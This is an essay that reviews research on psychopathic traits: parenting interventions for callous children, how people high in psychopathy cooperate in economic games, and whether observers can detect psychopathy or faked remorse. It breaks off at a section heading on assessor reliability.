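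When a boy pushes a girl to get a tricycle, his father might make him sit alone for a few minutes. The punishment works if the boy dislikes it and learns to link that dislike with pushing. A fearless child may not mind much, and he has already had his ride. Fleming and colleagues cite a theory that such a child registers an outcome as good or bad without taking in its details. On this theory, he counts the push as a success because getting the tricycle felt good, and neither the girl's tears nor the later punishment changes that.

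The father may then become angrier and less affectionate, which leaves the boy with even less affection to lose by misbehaving. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* describes how a child's persistence despite punishment wears down the parents' warmth and leads to harsher discipline.

Rewards avoid some of these difficulties. A token for giving the tricycle back requires only that the boy wants what the token buys. Fleming and colleagues report that in a 2005 study by David Hawes and Mark Dadds, parents of children referred to a clinic rated rewards as equally effective however callous the child was. But a boy who gives tricycles back for tokens may stop when nobody is there to reward him. A conscience is supposed to work even then. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* describes it as a set of internal regulators of behaviour that a person applies across situations.

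The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has argued that children can develop a conscience in different ways. An anxious child may need only mild discipline, because even a stern look makes him uncomfortable enough to learn from it. A fearless child feels too little discomfort for this to work, but he may adopt his parents' rules because he enjoys their company and wants to keep cooperating with them. *Psychopathy and Pride* describes two longitudinal studies that fit this account. Fearless children tended not to respond well to coercive discipline, and a positive relationship with their parents seemed a more promising way to socialise them.

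Kochanska and colleagues later studied young children with callous-unemotional traits directly. According to the *Annual Research Review* of early conduct problems, those who had a mutually responsive relationship with their mothers, or shared more happy moments with their fathers, went on to have fewer conduct problems. The researchers found no such association among children with lower levels of the traits. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* suggests that warmth may also help a child form attachments and respond to other people's distress. If so, warmth would help develop the missing feelings as well as substituting for them. We can't tell which of these happened from fewer conduct problems alone.

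Fearlessness also does not describe every child with callous-unemotional traits. *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes 45 clinic-referred children with the traits, 17 of whom had clinically significant anxiety. Fearlessness does not obviously explain the traits in those 17.

### Parenting trials

Early twin findings led some researchers to suspect that parent training would help callous children less than others, according to *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*. These programmes teach parents to praise good behaviour and respond consistently to bad behaviour. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* reports that Hawes and Dadds, who were among those who raised the concern, also found that the traits declined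 after parent training and remained lower six months later.

In a meta-analysis of 60 treatment studies, with 9,405 participants averaging ten years old, disruptive behaviour fell by 1.08 standard deviations in children with callous-unemotional traits and by 1.01 in children without them. Children with the traits improved just as much as the others, but they began treatment 1.18 standard deviations worse and finished 0.73 worse. A clinician who saw only their final scores might therefore wrongly conclude that treatment had failed them.

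The traits changed much less. The average effect on them across all treatments was 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Treatments with a parenting component did better, at 0.21. Changes in some individual trials were far larger. *Possible Interventions* describes a trial of home-based parent training with 66 families of children aged four to nine. Psychopathy scores in the treated group fell by 0.95 standard deviations and stayed down for 20 months. That figure compares the treated children with their own earlier scores. Families usually seek help when things are at their worst, so the children would probably have improved somewhat without treatment, and the smaller average is a safer guide.

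Eva Kimonis, an Australian psychologist, and her colleagues adapted parent-child interaction therapy to try to improve results for children with callous-unemotional traits. In the standard version, a therapist behind a one-way mirror coaches the parent through an earpiece, first in warm and attentive play and then in a consistent time-out procedure. The adapted version emphasises affection more, adds tokens for good behaviour to the time-out routine, and ends with seven sessions on recognising and responding to other people's distress. In a 2019 pilot with 23 families, the children's conduct and callous-unemotional traits both improved considerably, but the study had no comparison group.

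Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 families to the standard or adapted therapy. Each family had a child aged three to seven with serious conduct problems and raised callous-unemotional traits. Both groups improved during treatment, with no significant difference between them. Over the next three months, conduct worsened somewhat in the standard group and stayed steady in the adapted group, but the difference was statistically significant on only one conduct measure. For children who completed treatment, the table gives the percentage who, three months afterward, had improved by more than measurement error would explain.

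| Parents' ratings | Standard therapy | Adapted therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conduct problems | 71% | 88% |
| Callous-unemotional traits | 27% | 29% |
| Affective empathy | 19% | 7% |

Most of the children behaved better, but most were about as callous as before. The samples were small (7% is one child), and parents may notice a drop in tantrums sooner than a change in how their child feels. The two groups also differed in callousness and empathy at the outset, which makes the therapies hard to compare. Even so, there was no sign that the adapted therapy produced greater empathy than the standard one, although it included direct teaching about other people's distress.

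An earlier trial by Dadds and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added training in recognising emotions to parent training for 195 children aged 6 to 16. Among those with high callous-unemotional traits, the addition improved both empathy and conduct. But Fleming and colleagues note that the gain in empathy did not account for the improvement in conduct. The children may have behaved better because the exercises gave them more time with an attentive parent, or for some other unmeasured reason.

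Dadds had also found that young people with these traits temporarily recognised fear at normal levels when told to look at the eyes in photographs. Similarly, psychopathic offenders' brain responses moved towards normal when they were told to empathise.

Improved conduct is useful to someone deciding whether to trust such a child, even if the child's feelings have not changed. But it may be less secure than if they had. A parent can watch a five-year-old for most of the day and reward him within seconds, which no employer or parole officer can do for an adult.

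### Growing up, and the objection to the label

Children with callous-unemotional traits have a higher risk of adult psychopathy, even after researchers account for how badly the children behave. Researchers have no firm figure for how many don't become psychopathic, partly because the answer depends on the cutoffs used at each age. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of children count as having the traits, and one adult in a hundred meets the threshold for psychopathy. Even if all those adults had been in the top tenth as children, nine in ten of the high-scoring children would not have become psychopathic. The proportion who don't become psychopathic could be lower among children referred to a clinic for their conduct.

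The 2005 twin study, on which Viding was first author, described its seven-year-olds as having "early warning signs of life-long psychopathy". But in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, Viding and McCrory (2017) later argued that "psychopathy" is too harsh a word for children, because the traits are not fixed in childhood and nobody can be certain how a child will turn out. They prefer to speak of developmental risk.

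The label "psychopath" could also make matters worse. If a mother believes that her son is a psychopath, she may see each cruel act as proof of what he is and stop showing him affection, which is one of the few things that seem to help. Clinicians still need some way to identify these children, since they may need more reward and less punishment than others. "Limited prosocial emotions" is a milder name, but parents who look it up will soon come across the word "psychopath".

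Young people who have callous-unemotional traits without conduct problems are the most useful group for studying callousness apart from a disorderly life. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* found that those with stable traits but no symptoms of conduct disorder functioned well. This doesn't show that they were honest when nobody was checking, and their traits may have been milder.

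## Economic games: when people high in psychopathy cooperate

A parent can reward a callous child within seconds for behaving well, but adults often deal with each other unsupervised. Researchers study such dealings with economic games, in which people's choices decide how much money they and a partner receive. The rules set how much a player can gain or lose by cheating, so researchers can see whether people high in psychopathy cooperate when it is in their interest. If incentives can replace guilt, they should betray their partners more often than other people do when betrayal earns them more money, and about as rarely as others when it doesn't.

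### The prisoner's dilemma and the price of guilt

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, two traders might agree to exchange goods by post, and each can send the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). The table shows one trader's payoff in points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
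| Trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Trader defects | 5 | 1 |

If two people trade only once, each does better by defecting, earning 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeated trade can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *p* of another one, and that the partner cooperates until he receives an empty box and then never again. A trader who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. A trader who cheats gets 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, so he can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 1/2. This threshold is the immediate gain from cheating (5 − 3) divided by the difference between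 the points from cheating and the points in each later round (5 − 1).

If cheating an honest partner makes the trader feel guilty enough to cancel out 1 point, cheating is worth only 4, and the threshold falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. If the guilt cancels out 2 points, cheating a cooperator gains nothing even in a single round, and if it cancels out more, cheating leaves the trader worse off than cooperating. This guilt does not help with a partner who defects, since a trader who expects an empty box still does better by sending one.

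A guiltless trader and one whose guilt lowers the payoff from cheating by 1 should both be honest when the chance of further trade is 60%, but at 40% only the one who feels guilt should be. Anyone dealing with guiltless people who think ahead could therefore keep them honest by making future dealings likely enough.

### Games played only once

A player may defect in the prisoner's dilemma because he expects his partner to cheat, even if he would feel guilty about cheating an honest one. The trust game separates fear of being cheated from willingness to cheat, because the players move in turn. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, ran a version of it in two Greek prisons. If the first player did not trust the second, each received €10. If he did, the total rose to €40, and the second player either split it equally or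 kept €35 and left his partner €5. The second player had no reason to fear being cheated, so that fear could not explain keeping the €35.

Thirty of the 46 second players split the money. Those who kept it scored higher on primary psychopathy, averaging 41 against 33 on a scale from 16 to 64, but not significantly higher on secondary psychopathy. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, prisoners who defected scored higher on both. The men played anonymously with no guards present, so betrayal had no consequences for them, and a lack of guilt should matter most under those conditions.

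The samples were small. Primary psychopathy scores were available for only 13 of the men who kept the €35. All the prisoners filled in the questionnaire after playing, and a man who has just kept his partner's share may be more willing to agree that looking after himself comes first. The researchers also got the impression that many prisoners doubted the research team was independent of the prison authorities. Some psychopathic men may have cooperated for that reason, which would hide part of any difference.

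In another game, prisoners playing public officials chose between bids from two "firms". Officials who picked the bid with the larger bribe scored much higher on psychopathy than those who picked the better project, although the firms' bribes were unrelated to the scores. But there were only 23 officials, and those who chose quality averaged 15.7 on primary psychopathy, which is below the minimum possible score of 16 for 16 statements rated from 1 to 4. The researchers may have scored these sessions differently, so this result deserves less weight.

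None of these games measured guilt. In *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019) came closer by asking participants how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less money in a trust game. The 63 participants played second, and the partner's investment quadrupled. In each round, they guessed how much the partner expected back and decided how much to return.

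Participants guessed their partners' expectations fairly well, and their guesses were not significantly related to their psychopathy scores. But higher scorers on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory said they would have felt less guilt (r = −.33). In a statistical model of participants' choices, higher scorers also appeared to give guilt less weight (r = −.28). The model estimated that weight largely from how much money people returned, however, so a low estimate could reflect ordinary stinginess.

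The link with actual betrayal was weaker. The correlation between total scores on the inventory and the share of money returned was −.22, which was not statistically significant, and only the fearless dominance factor had a stronger correlation (−.26). The same participants also completed the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, and their total scores were unrelated to the money they returned. Their reports of guilt are evidence that some high scorers expect to feel less of it, but they do not show that this made them much less trustworthy.

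Larger collections of studies also suggest that personality has a modest effect. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits and six economic games. No trait had an average correlation with prosocial choices stronger than .26. For psychopathy and three related traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism), the averages were between −.11 and −.18, and there were unusually strong signs that journals had favoured positive results for these traits. Even at −.18, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy would be less cooperative than average, compared with 50 if there were no association.

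Thielmann and colleagues also asked which features of a game allow personality to affect behaviour. Most of the traits that predicted selfishness or generosity were conceptually linked to such a feature, especially the chance to exploit someone. This fits the traders' example, since callousness can make little difference when there is nothing to gain by betraying someone.

### When the partner can retaliate

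Incentives should reduce the difference between callous people and others. Gunschera and colleagues (2022) tested this in a series of meta-analyses, *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*. People with higher levels of psychopathy cooperated less, but they did not differ from others in how much knowing whether a partner could retaliate influenced their decisions. Whether they earned more or less money than others depended on the game.

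That is encouraging for anyone who relies on incentives, because it suggests that high scorers notice threats and respond to them. But someone can respond to a threat as much as other people do and still behave worse than they do. Suppose most people would give $4 out of $10 to a powerless partner and $5 to a partner who could punish them. A callous person might give $2 and $3, which is the same one-dollar increase but less money in each case.

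In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject it, and then neither gets anything. *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* reports that people high in primary psychopathy offered strangers less in both games, though the money was imaginary. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* reports that they also chose unfair options more often, whether or not the partner could take revenge.

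An unfair offer in the ultimatum game can also earn the proposer less money. Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman (2013), in *Bargaining with the devil*, asked 210 American students how they would respond to various splits of a hypothetical $10. About 45% rejected an offer of $3, but only 3% rejected $5. A player facing these students would make $3.86 on average by offering $3, and $4.86 by offering $5. Someone who cared only about money should therefore prefer the equal split, so a lack of guilt alone can't explain a lower offer.

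The students with higher psychopathy scores were also somewhat more likely to reject the $3, giving it up so that their partner would lose $7. They were not behaving like the guiltless trader in the example, who cares only about his own points, and spite or anger can make a person harder to predict than greed does.

### Partners they might meet again

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge whether they will deal with someone again. Gervais and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, studied whether such judgements affected students with different levels of primary psychopathy. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) describe the procedure in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*. The researchers put 105 students into groups of three same-sex strangers. After talking for ten minutes, the students unexpectedly played a one-round prisoner's dilemma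 with each of their two partners. In each game, a player could keep $3 or transfer it to the partner, who would receive double. If both transferred, each ended up with $6, but a player who kept the money while the partner transferred ended up with $9.

The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions. Those high in primary psychopathy were less cooperative mainly with partners who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common, such as a shared friend or academic subject. Gervais and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of betraying people who seem to offer little in future, such as a rude stranger or someone they are unlikely to see again, and cooperating with the rest.

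With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperation in repeated play would be (9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = 1/2, the same as for the traders. A student who shares a hall of residence with his partner may expect to meet her again and treat the game as the start of a longer relationship. The experiment itself gave him no reason to do so, because each player made only one choice towards each partner, and the researchers replaced one player's earnings in each group with a random but realistic amount so that nobody could work out who had defected. The students may have been following habits that serve them well elsewhere.

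The finding also bears on an older theory by Linda Mealey, which *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* summarises. Mealey proposed that primary psychopaths follow a fixed strategy of cheating, while people high in secondary psychopathy cheat or cooperate depending on circumstances. But the students who varied their behaviour in Gervais's experiment were those with high primary scores. Most of them probably had much milder traits than the people Mealey had in mind, so both accounts could be correct.

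The pattern has other possible explanations. A callous student who defects on someone who kept interrupting may be annoyed. The researchers also did not assign partners to interrupt or to share a friend, so some students may have talked in a way that made both an interruption and a later defection more likely. The study is good evidence that high scorers do not betray everyone they can, but weaker evidence that they calculate the value of each acquaintance.

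### Games with many rounds

Repeated games provide a more direct test, because defection can cost the player money in later rounds. In Berg's study, students played ten rounds against a computer that used tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move. With the traders' payoffs, a player who always cooperated would earn 30 points, and one who always defected would earn 14. Yet defection correlated at .31 with primary psychopathy and .21 with secondary psychopathy. High scorers defected more although all the students had little reason to feel guilty, since they knew that the partner was imaginary.

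*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more severe cases. Twenty-four psychopathic male patients and 24 men from the general population played against a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. The patients defected more often than the other men.

Balbuena and colleagues recruited 60 male students from the top and bottom quarters of psychopathy scores. The men played 40 rounds in pairs for real money, with payoffs of 5, 2.5, 1 and 0. Overall, the high scorers did not defect significantly more often than the low scorers. They betrayed cooperative partners about as often (42% of cases against 45%), but after a partner had defected, they defected in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for the low scorers.

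The statistical test for that last difference treated 2,400 choices from only 60 men as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The payoffs also let two players do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating, so some apparent betrayals may have been part of an unspoken arrangement. Even so, the high scorers showed no sign of being unable to cooperate over 40 rounds.

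Balbuena and colleagues then simulated a population of players using the students' average rates of defection. Strategies that earned more became more common. When strict tit-for-tat made up 5% of the starting population, it eventually drove out both groups' strategies in all 50 runs. A laxer version let 15% of defections go unpunished and defected without provocation 15% of the time. It lost to the high scorers' strategy in every run. Unlike people, the simulated players never adapted to their opponents, but the contrast illustrates how occasional lapses in enforcement could make exploitation worthwhile.

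The length of the relationship should matter too, since a guiltless player has more to lose by cheating early in a long game. *Situational Affordances and Psychopathy*, a Brock University dissertation, tested this with a meta-analysis and an experiment. The meta-analysis found that the association between psychopathy and exploitation depended on whether people played one round or several. In the experiment, the same people played prisoner's dilemmas of different lengths. The length of the game did not change the association between psychopathy and exploitation, but it did change the association between psychopathy and success. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are more useful in brief encounters and a disadvantage in stable relationships.

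This doesn't fit well with the idea that incentives replace guilt. Everyone may have exploited their partners less in long games, but high scorers still did so more than others, even though it lost them money. Gervais's students seemed to adjust to the prospect of future dealings, while the dissertation's participants did not adjust enough. Perhaps cooperating with a friend of a friend is easier than repeatedly resisting a quick gain over dozens of rounds.

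### Conflicting results, small stakes and student samples

Researchers also disagree about which psychopathic traits make people defect. Berg and colleagues found that self-centred impulsivity predicted defection but fearless dominance didn't. *The psychopath's dilemma* links defection mainly to Machiavellian egocentricity, a ruthless self-interest that is part of the self-centred impulsivity factor. But in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019) had 192 people play 30 rounds against a computer and found that only fearless dominance consistently predicted less cooperation, with a very small effect.

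Chance could explain much of this disagreement. The correlation between impulsivity and defection was .18 in Berg's study and about .02 in Testori's, a difference that could easily arise in samples of around 200. The games were also framed differently. Testori's participants played rival shopkeepers and defected by selling at a sale price instead of the standard price. Few people would feel guilty about that, because cutting prices is ordinary competition.

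Small stakes are another problem. Balbuena's students received $5 for taking part and one cent per point, so 40 rounds of full cooperation would have earned each player an extra dollar. In several other experiments, the money was imaginary. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the guiltless trader's threshold at 1/2. But if guilt still takes only 1 point from the other trader, his threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.49, and the two should behave almost alike. Guilt may grow with the harm done, but if it doesn't, games with small stakes could exaggerate how much difference guilt makes to large frauds.

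Most participants have also been students, whose high scores are high only compared with other students. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* describes a 2022 search for relevant research on offenders, in which only 16 of the 807 studies found qualified. People who behave selfishly in one game also often don't in another. According to Thielmann and colleagues, choices in different games correlate at around .40, so no single game reliably predicts how someone would treat an employer or a lender.

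### How far incentives replace guilt

Many people who score high in psychopathy cooperate when they have reason to, so a lack of guilt does not by itself make someone impossible to deal with. But incentives seem to narrow the difference in cooperation between high scorers and others more often than they remove it. Impulsivity is one likely reason, and the traders' example shows how it could have this effect.

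Suppose a trader without guilt is impatient and values a point in the next round at only 0.6 of a point today. He will be honest only if 0.6 × *p* is at least 1/2, where *p* is the chance of another exchange. If that chance is 80%, 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48, so he cheats, although a patient trader without guilt would not. An equally impatient trader for whom guilt is as bad as losing 1 point would stay honest, because guilt, which he feels at once, lowers his threshold to 1/3. Impulsivity should therefore reduce cooperation most in people who also lack guilt. If a trader without guilt values the next round at less than half of the present one, even the certainty of further trade won't keep him honest.

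The experiments only partly support this account. Secondary psychopathy was associated with defection among Berg's students and the Greek prisoners, but impulsivity was not associated with defection in Testori's game. Berg and colleagues also cite a 1976 study in which people high in secondary psychopathy were worse than others at predicting that a partner would defect after they themselves had defected, and retaliation can't deter people who don't expect it. Impulsivity also matters outside the laboratory, notably in reoffending.

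Incentives can also fail when a cheat is able to leave, which most repeated games don't allow. Berg's, Testori's and Balbuena's participants all had to keep playing the same partner. A dishonest trader can avoid punishment by finding new customers in another town. Shared records can prevent this if his new customers can see them.

Someone who has to rely on a callous and impulsive person should therefore make rewards and penalties quick as well as large. For example, weekly pay for finished work would be a better safeguard than a generous year-end bonus.

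## Experiments on whether strangers notice psychopathy

Frequent payments and close supervision cost money. If employers and lenders could spot psychopathy in a short conversation, they could reserve these safeguards for the few people who need them and trust everyone else. Psychologists have tested this by showing untrained observers short videos of people with different levels of psychopathy. They have also asked people to fake fear or remorse, to see whether those with psychopathic traits are more convincing. Observers often detect the traits slightly better than chance, but some people with these traits may be unusually good at faking emotions.

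### Judging prisoners from a few seconds of video

Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick (2009) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Detecting psychopathy from thin slices of behavior*. They took clips of up to 20 seconds from videotaped PCL-R interviews with 96 male prisoners, leaving out any talk of crime. Some clips had only sound, some only video, and some both. Forty students read short descriptions of psychopathy and its two factors, then rated from 1 to 7 how well each man fitted them.

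The students' average ratings were moderately accurate. In a later analysis of 88 of the clips, the ratings correlated at .35 with Factor 1 scores, .26 with Factor 2 scores and .23 with total scores. With a correlation of .35, about 61 of every 100 men with above-average Factor 1 scores would receive above-average ratings, compared with 50 if the students were guessing.

However, averaging 40 people's ratings cancels out many of their individual errors, and a landlord or employer usually has only one opinion to go on. The level of agreement among the students implies that a typical student's ratings of overall psychopathy would correlate with PCL-R totals at only about .13. Averaging three students' independent ratings would raise the correlation to about .18.

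The ratings were most accurate for the 5- and 10-second clips. Each man appeared in only one clip, and there were only about 30 men for each length, so the men in the 20-second clips may have been harder to judge. Some psychologists suggest instead that people sense something wrong at first and are then won over by the psychopathic person's charm. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* also describes a meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal of brief observations in general, in which accuracy averaged .39 and did not depend on how long people watched.

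Another weakness is that the clips came from the same interviews used to score the men. An assessor who found a man glib would have raised his psychopathy score for it, and the students then watched a few seconds of the same interview. The students' ratings might have been less accurate against an independent measure, such as how the men treated their business partners.

Researchers later coded the men's expressions, gestures and words to find out what the students had noticed. Men with higher Factor 1 scores gestured more, used more angry words (such as "hate" and "liar") and were more likely to smile with their eyes as well as their mouths. The students gave higher Factor 1 ratings to men who did these things, so they were relying on useful cues. They also treated smooth speech, with few "ums", as a sign of psychopathy, although it didn't indicate psychopathy in these clips.

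### Students, women in custody and photographs

Prisoners include many people with extreme scores, who may be easier to spot. Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) tested a more ordinary group in *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*. They used videos of the 105 students who had talked in groups of three before playing the prisoner's dilemma in Gervais's experiment. Another 108 students each watched the first 90 seconds of three conversations and filled in a psychopathy questionnaire about each speaker.

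The judges' ratings of primary psychopathy were related to the speakers' own answers only when the judges could hear what people said. Even then, a difference of one standard deviation in a speaker's self-reported primary psychopathy went with a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations in the judges' ratings. The ratings and answers were unrelated when the judges watched silent video or heard a soundtrack that kept the rhythm and pitch of speech but hid the words. In Fowler's experiment, by contrast, the students did well with silent clips.

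The speaker's ethnicity made more difference to the ratings. The judges rated White speakers about 0.2 standard deviations higher in primary psychopathy than other speakers, although the two groups' own answers did not differ significantly. Once Manson and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, the small link between the ratings and the speakers' answers was no longer significant.

The judges also reported how much they trusted people in general. With full sound, more trusting judges were less accurate about speakers high in primary psychopathy. Trusting judges tended to give everyone somewhat lower ratings, which produces the largest errors for the highest scorers, so they may not have been worse at telling people apart. By the same reasoning, suspicious judges should be wrong more often about low scorers, who are much more common. Judges who described themselves as empathetic were no more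 accurate than others, and with silent video they were less accurate.

In *Individual Differences and Rating Errors in First Impressions of Psychopathy*, Gillen, Bergstrøm and Forth (2016) found no significant accuracy. They showed 67 students 10-second clips of 22 women in custody, and compared the average ratings with PCL-R scores for 21 of the women. The correlations ranged from −.06 to .24. With 21 women, a correlation would have to be about .43 to be significant, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as Fowler's. We therefore can't conclude from it whether psychopathy is harder to notice in women. The students also associated psychopathy with violence much more strongly than the women's PCL-R scores and self-reported violence warranted.

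Masui, Yoshizumi and Nakajima (2024) report in *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad traits* that 170 Japanese participants could judge psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism from photographs of women but not of men. Each photograph was a composite of several people's faces. A composite can bring out a slight average difference that nobody could see in a single face, so the result is weak evidence that people could judge a job applicant from her photograph.

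### Faking fear and remorse

Someone who wants to deceive others doesn't have to hide every sign of psychopathy if he can show the right emotion when it matters. *The Mask of Sanity Revisited* (Book, Methot and colleagues, 2015) describes three experiments that tested for this ability.

In the first experiment, prisoners, men from the local community and male students imitated a frightened face in a photograph, and other students rated how genuine each imitation looked. Men who scored higher on self-reported primary psychopathy tended to be rated as more convincing. The correlation was .35 among the students and .32 among the prisoners and community men combined. But the prisoners' PCL-R totals were almost unrelated to the ratings (.02). The men could see the photograph throughout, and imitating a face is probably easier than looking frightened at the right moment in a conversation.

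In the second experiment, 45 male students described on video something they had done and did not regret, while pretending to be sorry. They could win lottery tickets for doing it well. Total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how genuine the remorse looked (a correlation of −.01). Scores for fearlessness and social confidence, which Book and colleagues treat as equivalent to Factor 1, had a weak and non-significant correlation of .14 with how genuine it looked. That correlation rose to .42 after the researchers controlled for impulsive and self-centred traits, which were associated with less convincing remorse.

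The figure of .42 is doubtful. For the correlation to rise from .14 to .42 through this adjustment, the two sets of traits would have to correlate with each other at about .67. The adjusted correlation for the impulsive traits should then be about −.46, but the paper gives −.32, so at least one of the published figures seems to be wrong. Even if .42 is correct, it describes what confident people would be like if they were no more impulsive than others, but a parole board or an investor meets people with both sets of traits.

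In the third experiment, 70 students watched four violent offenders fake remorse. One man was high on both PCL-R factors, one was low on both, one was high only on Factor 1, and one was high only on Factor 2. The two men with high Factor 1 scores seemed the most genuine, and the differences were large. But even if Factor 1 had nothing to do with acting ability, those two men would have a one in six chance of taking the top two places. Adding more observers would not change this, because it would only measure more exactly how convincing these four men were.

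A later experiment, described in *Men with psychopathic tendencies are better at faking remorse, study finds* (Dolan, 2021), found a more general effect. Brazil, Dias and Forth filmed 46 male students who were also pretending to regret something hurtful, and 1,060 other students rated them. Men with more psychopathic traits overall seemed more genuine and trustworthy. Total scores made no difference in Book's experiment, perhaps because Book's questionnaire gives more weight to boldness. Both experiments also had so few speakers that chance could explain much of the disagreement.

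None of the speakers in these remorse experiments was truly sorry, so the experiments can't show how well observers tell real remorse from fake. The results suggest only that some people fake remorse more convincingly than others.

In *Psychopathy and Ratings of Persuasiveness*, online workers recorded product pitches, some improvised and some scripted. Bold people were slightly more persuasive when they improvised. People high in meanness or disinhibition were slightly less persuasive, and less trusted, when they followed a script. Skill at lying may therefore depend more on confidence than on callousness or a lack of guilt.

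In *The Mask of Sanity*, Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) tested whether psychopathic offenders have unusual control over their facial expressions. They showed frightening, sad and happy film scenes to 42 psychopathic offenders, 42 other offenders and 26 people from the general population. Participants tried to hide their feelings during one set of scenes and show them during another. All three groups could hide their expressions. The psychopathic offenders were no better at this than the others, and no less expressive when they tried to show what they felt. Every group had a slower heart rate when hiding emotion, which suggests that it took psychopathic offenders some effort too.

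This is fair evidence against the idea that psychopathic people are unusually good at hiding their emotions. It is weaker evidence about faking, because the participants were showing or hiding their reactions to a film and did not have to invent a feeling. An offender with only an ordinary ability to hide emotion could still tell a very convincing story about how sorry he is. Expressions of fear and sadness were also too rare for Nentjes and colleagues to analyse, so they relied on other signs, such as smiles, surprise and blinking.

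### Why noticeable people can still deceive

The experiments on detection and on faking can both be right, because detection is accurate only on average. Even with 40 students' ratings combined, about 39 of every 100 prisoners with above-average Factor 1 scores would receive below-average ratings. A swindler who happens to make a good impression could be one of them.

Observers in the two kinds of experiment also answer different questions. Fowler's students had just read that psychopaths can be superficially charming, so they could count a man's warm smile against him. Most people who meet a smiling, animated stranger have had no such warning and may like him for his manner. Gillen and colleagues report that Fowler's students also tended to find the men they rated as more psychopathic more likeable and attractive. A woman who meets such a man at a party may therefore notice the same features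 as Fowler's students and lend him money because of them.

Observers who notice a trait also can't reliably predict from it what someone will do next. Manson's judges picked up a faint sign of primary psychopathy, but many of the students with high scores had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and some with low scores hadn't. Predicting betrayal from a smile is therefore open to error twice, first in inferring the trait and then in inferring the behavior.

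Deceivers can also choose their victims. An experiment assigns observers to speakers, so its average accuracy includes suspicious people who would have walked away outside the experiment. A man selling worthless shares can talk to 50 people and spend his time on the three who seem to believe him. If trusting people are the most likely to misjudge him, his customers will be worse at detecting him than the average person.

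### How many of the people an observer flags are psychopathic

Suppose an interviewer could identify 80% of psychopathic people (his sensitivity) and correctly clear 80% of everyone else (his specificity). That would be much better than the accuracy in these experiments, but he would still be wrong about many of the people he flagged. If a proportion *p* of the people he meets are psychopathic, the share of flagged people who are psychopathic is 0.8*p*/(0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)). The table shows the results for 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence. Researchers often estimate that about 1% of the general population is psychopathic, and about 15% of the male offenders Hare described scored 30 or more.

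| Prevalence | Psychopathic people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |
| 15% | 120 of 150 | 170 of 850 | 41% |
| 25% | 200 of 250 | 150 of 750 | 57% |

If 1% of applicants were psychopathic, a company that rejected everyone the interviewer flagged would turn away 198 suitable people to avoid eight psychopathic ones. In a prison where a quarter of the men are psychopathic, most of his flags would be correct, but he would still wrongly flag 150 men and miss 50 who are psychopathic.

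Real impressions would do worse. Fowler's best correlation between ratings and scores was .35, for Factor 1. If both follow a bell curve, an observer this accurate who caught about 54% of the highest-scoring 1% would also wrongly flag about 20% of everyone else, and fewer than 3% of his flags would be correct. With the same rate of wrong flags, he would catch about 41% of the highest-scoring quarter, and about 40% of his flags would be correct. Flagging people at random would make 25% correct, so his impressions would help, but not enough to justify keeping someone in prison.

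People being assessed also have more reason to try to make a good impression than Fowler's prisoners did. Those men had volunteered for research, and the students who watched them had no power over their release. Robinson and Rogers (2015) point out in *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders* that offenders may try to hide a lack of empathy so that assessors don't think they are callous. A parole board should expect both sincere and insincere men to try to look sorry when their release depends on it.

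Impressions may still be useful for deciding what to check. If an applicant's charm makes a manager uneasy, she can phone two more of his former employers, which wastes only a little time if her suspicion is wrong. She should make the same calls about an applicant she likes, since a dishonest applicant would try to make a good impression. If several people interview him, they should write down their ratings before they talk to each other, because averaging the ratings helps most when the interviewers make different mistakes. Averaging won't remove a bias they share, such as the one Manson's judges showed towards White speakers.

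## How reliably trained assessors score psychopathy

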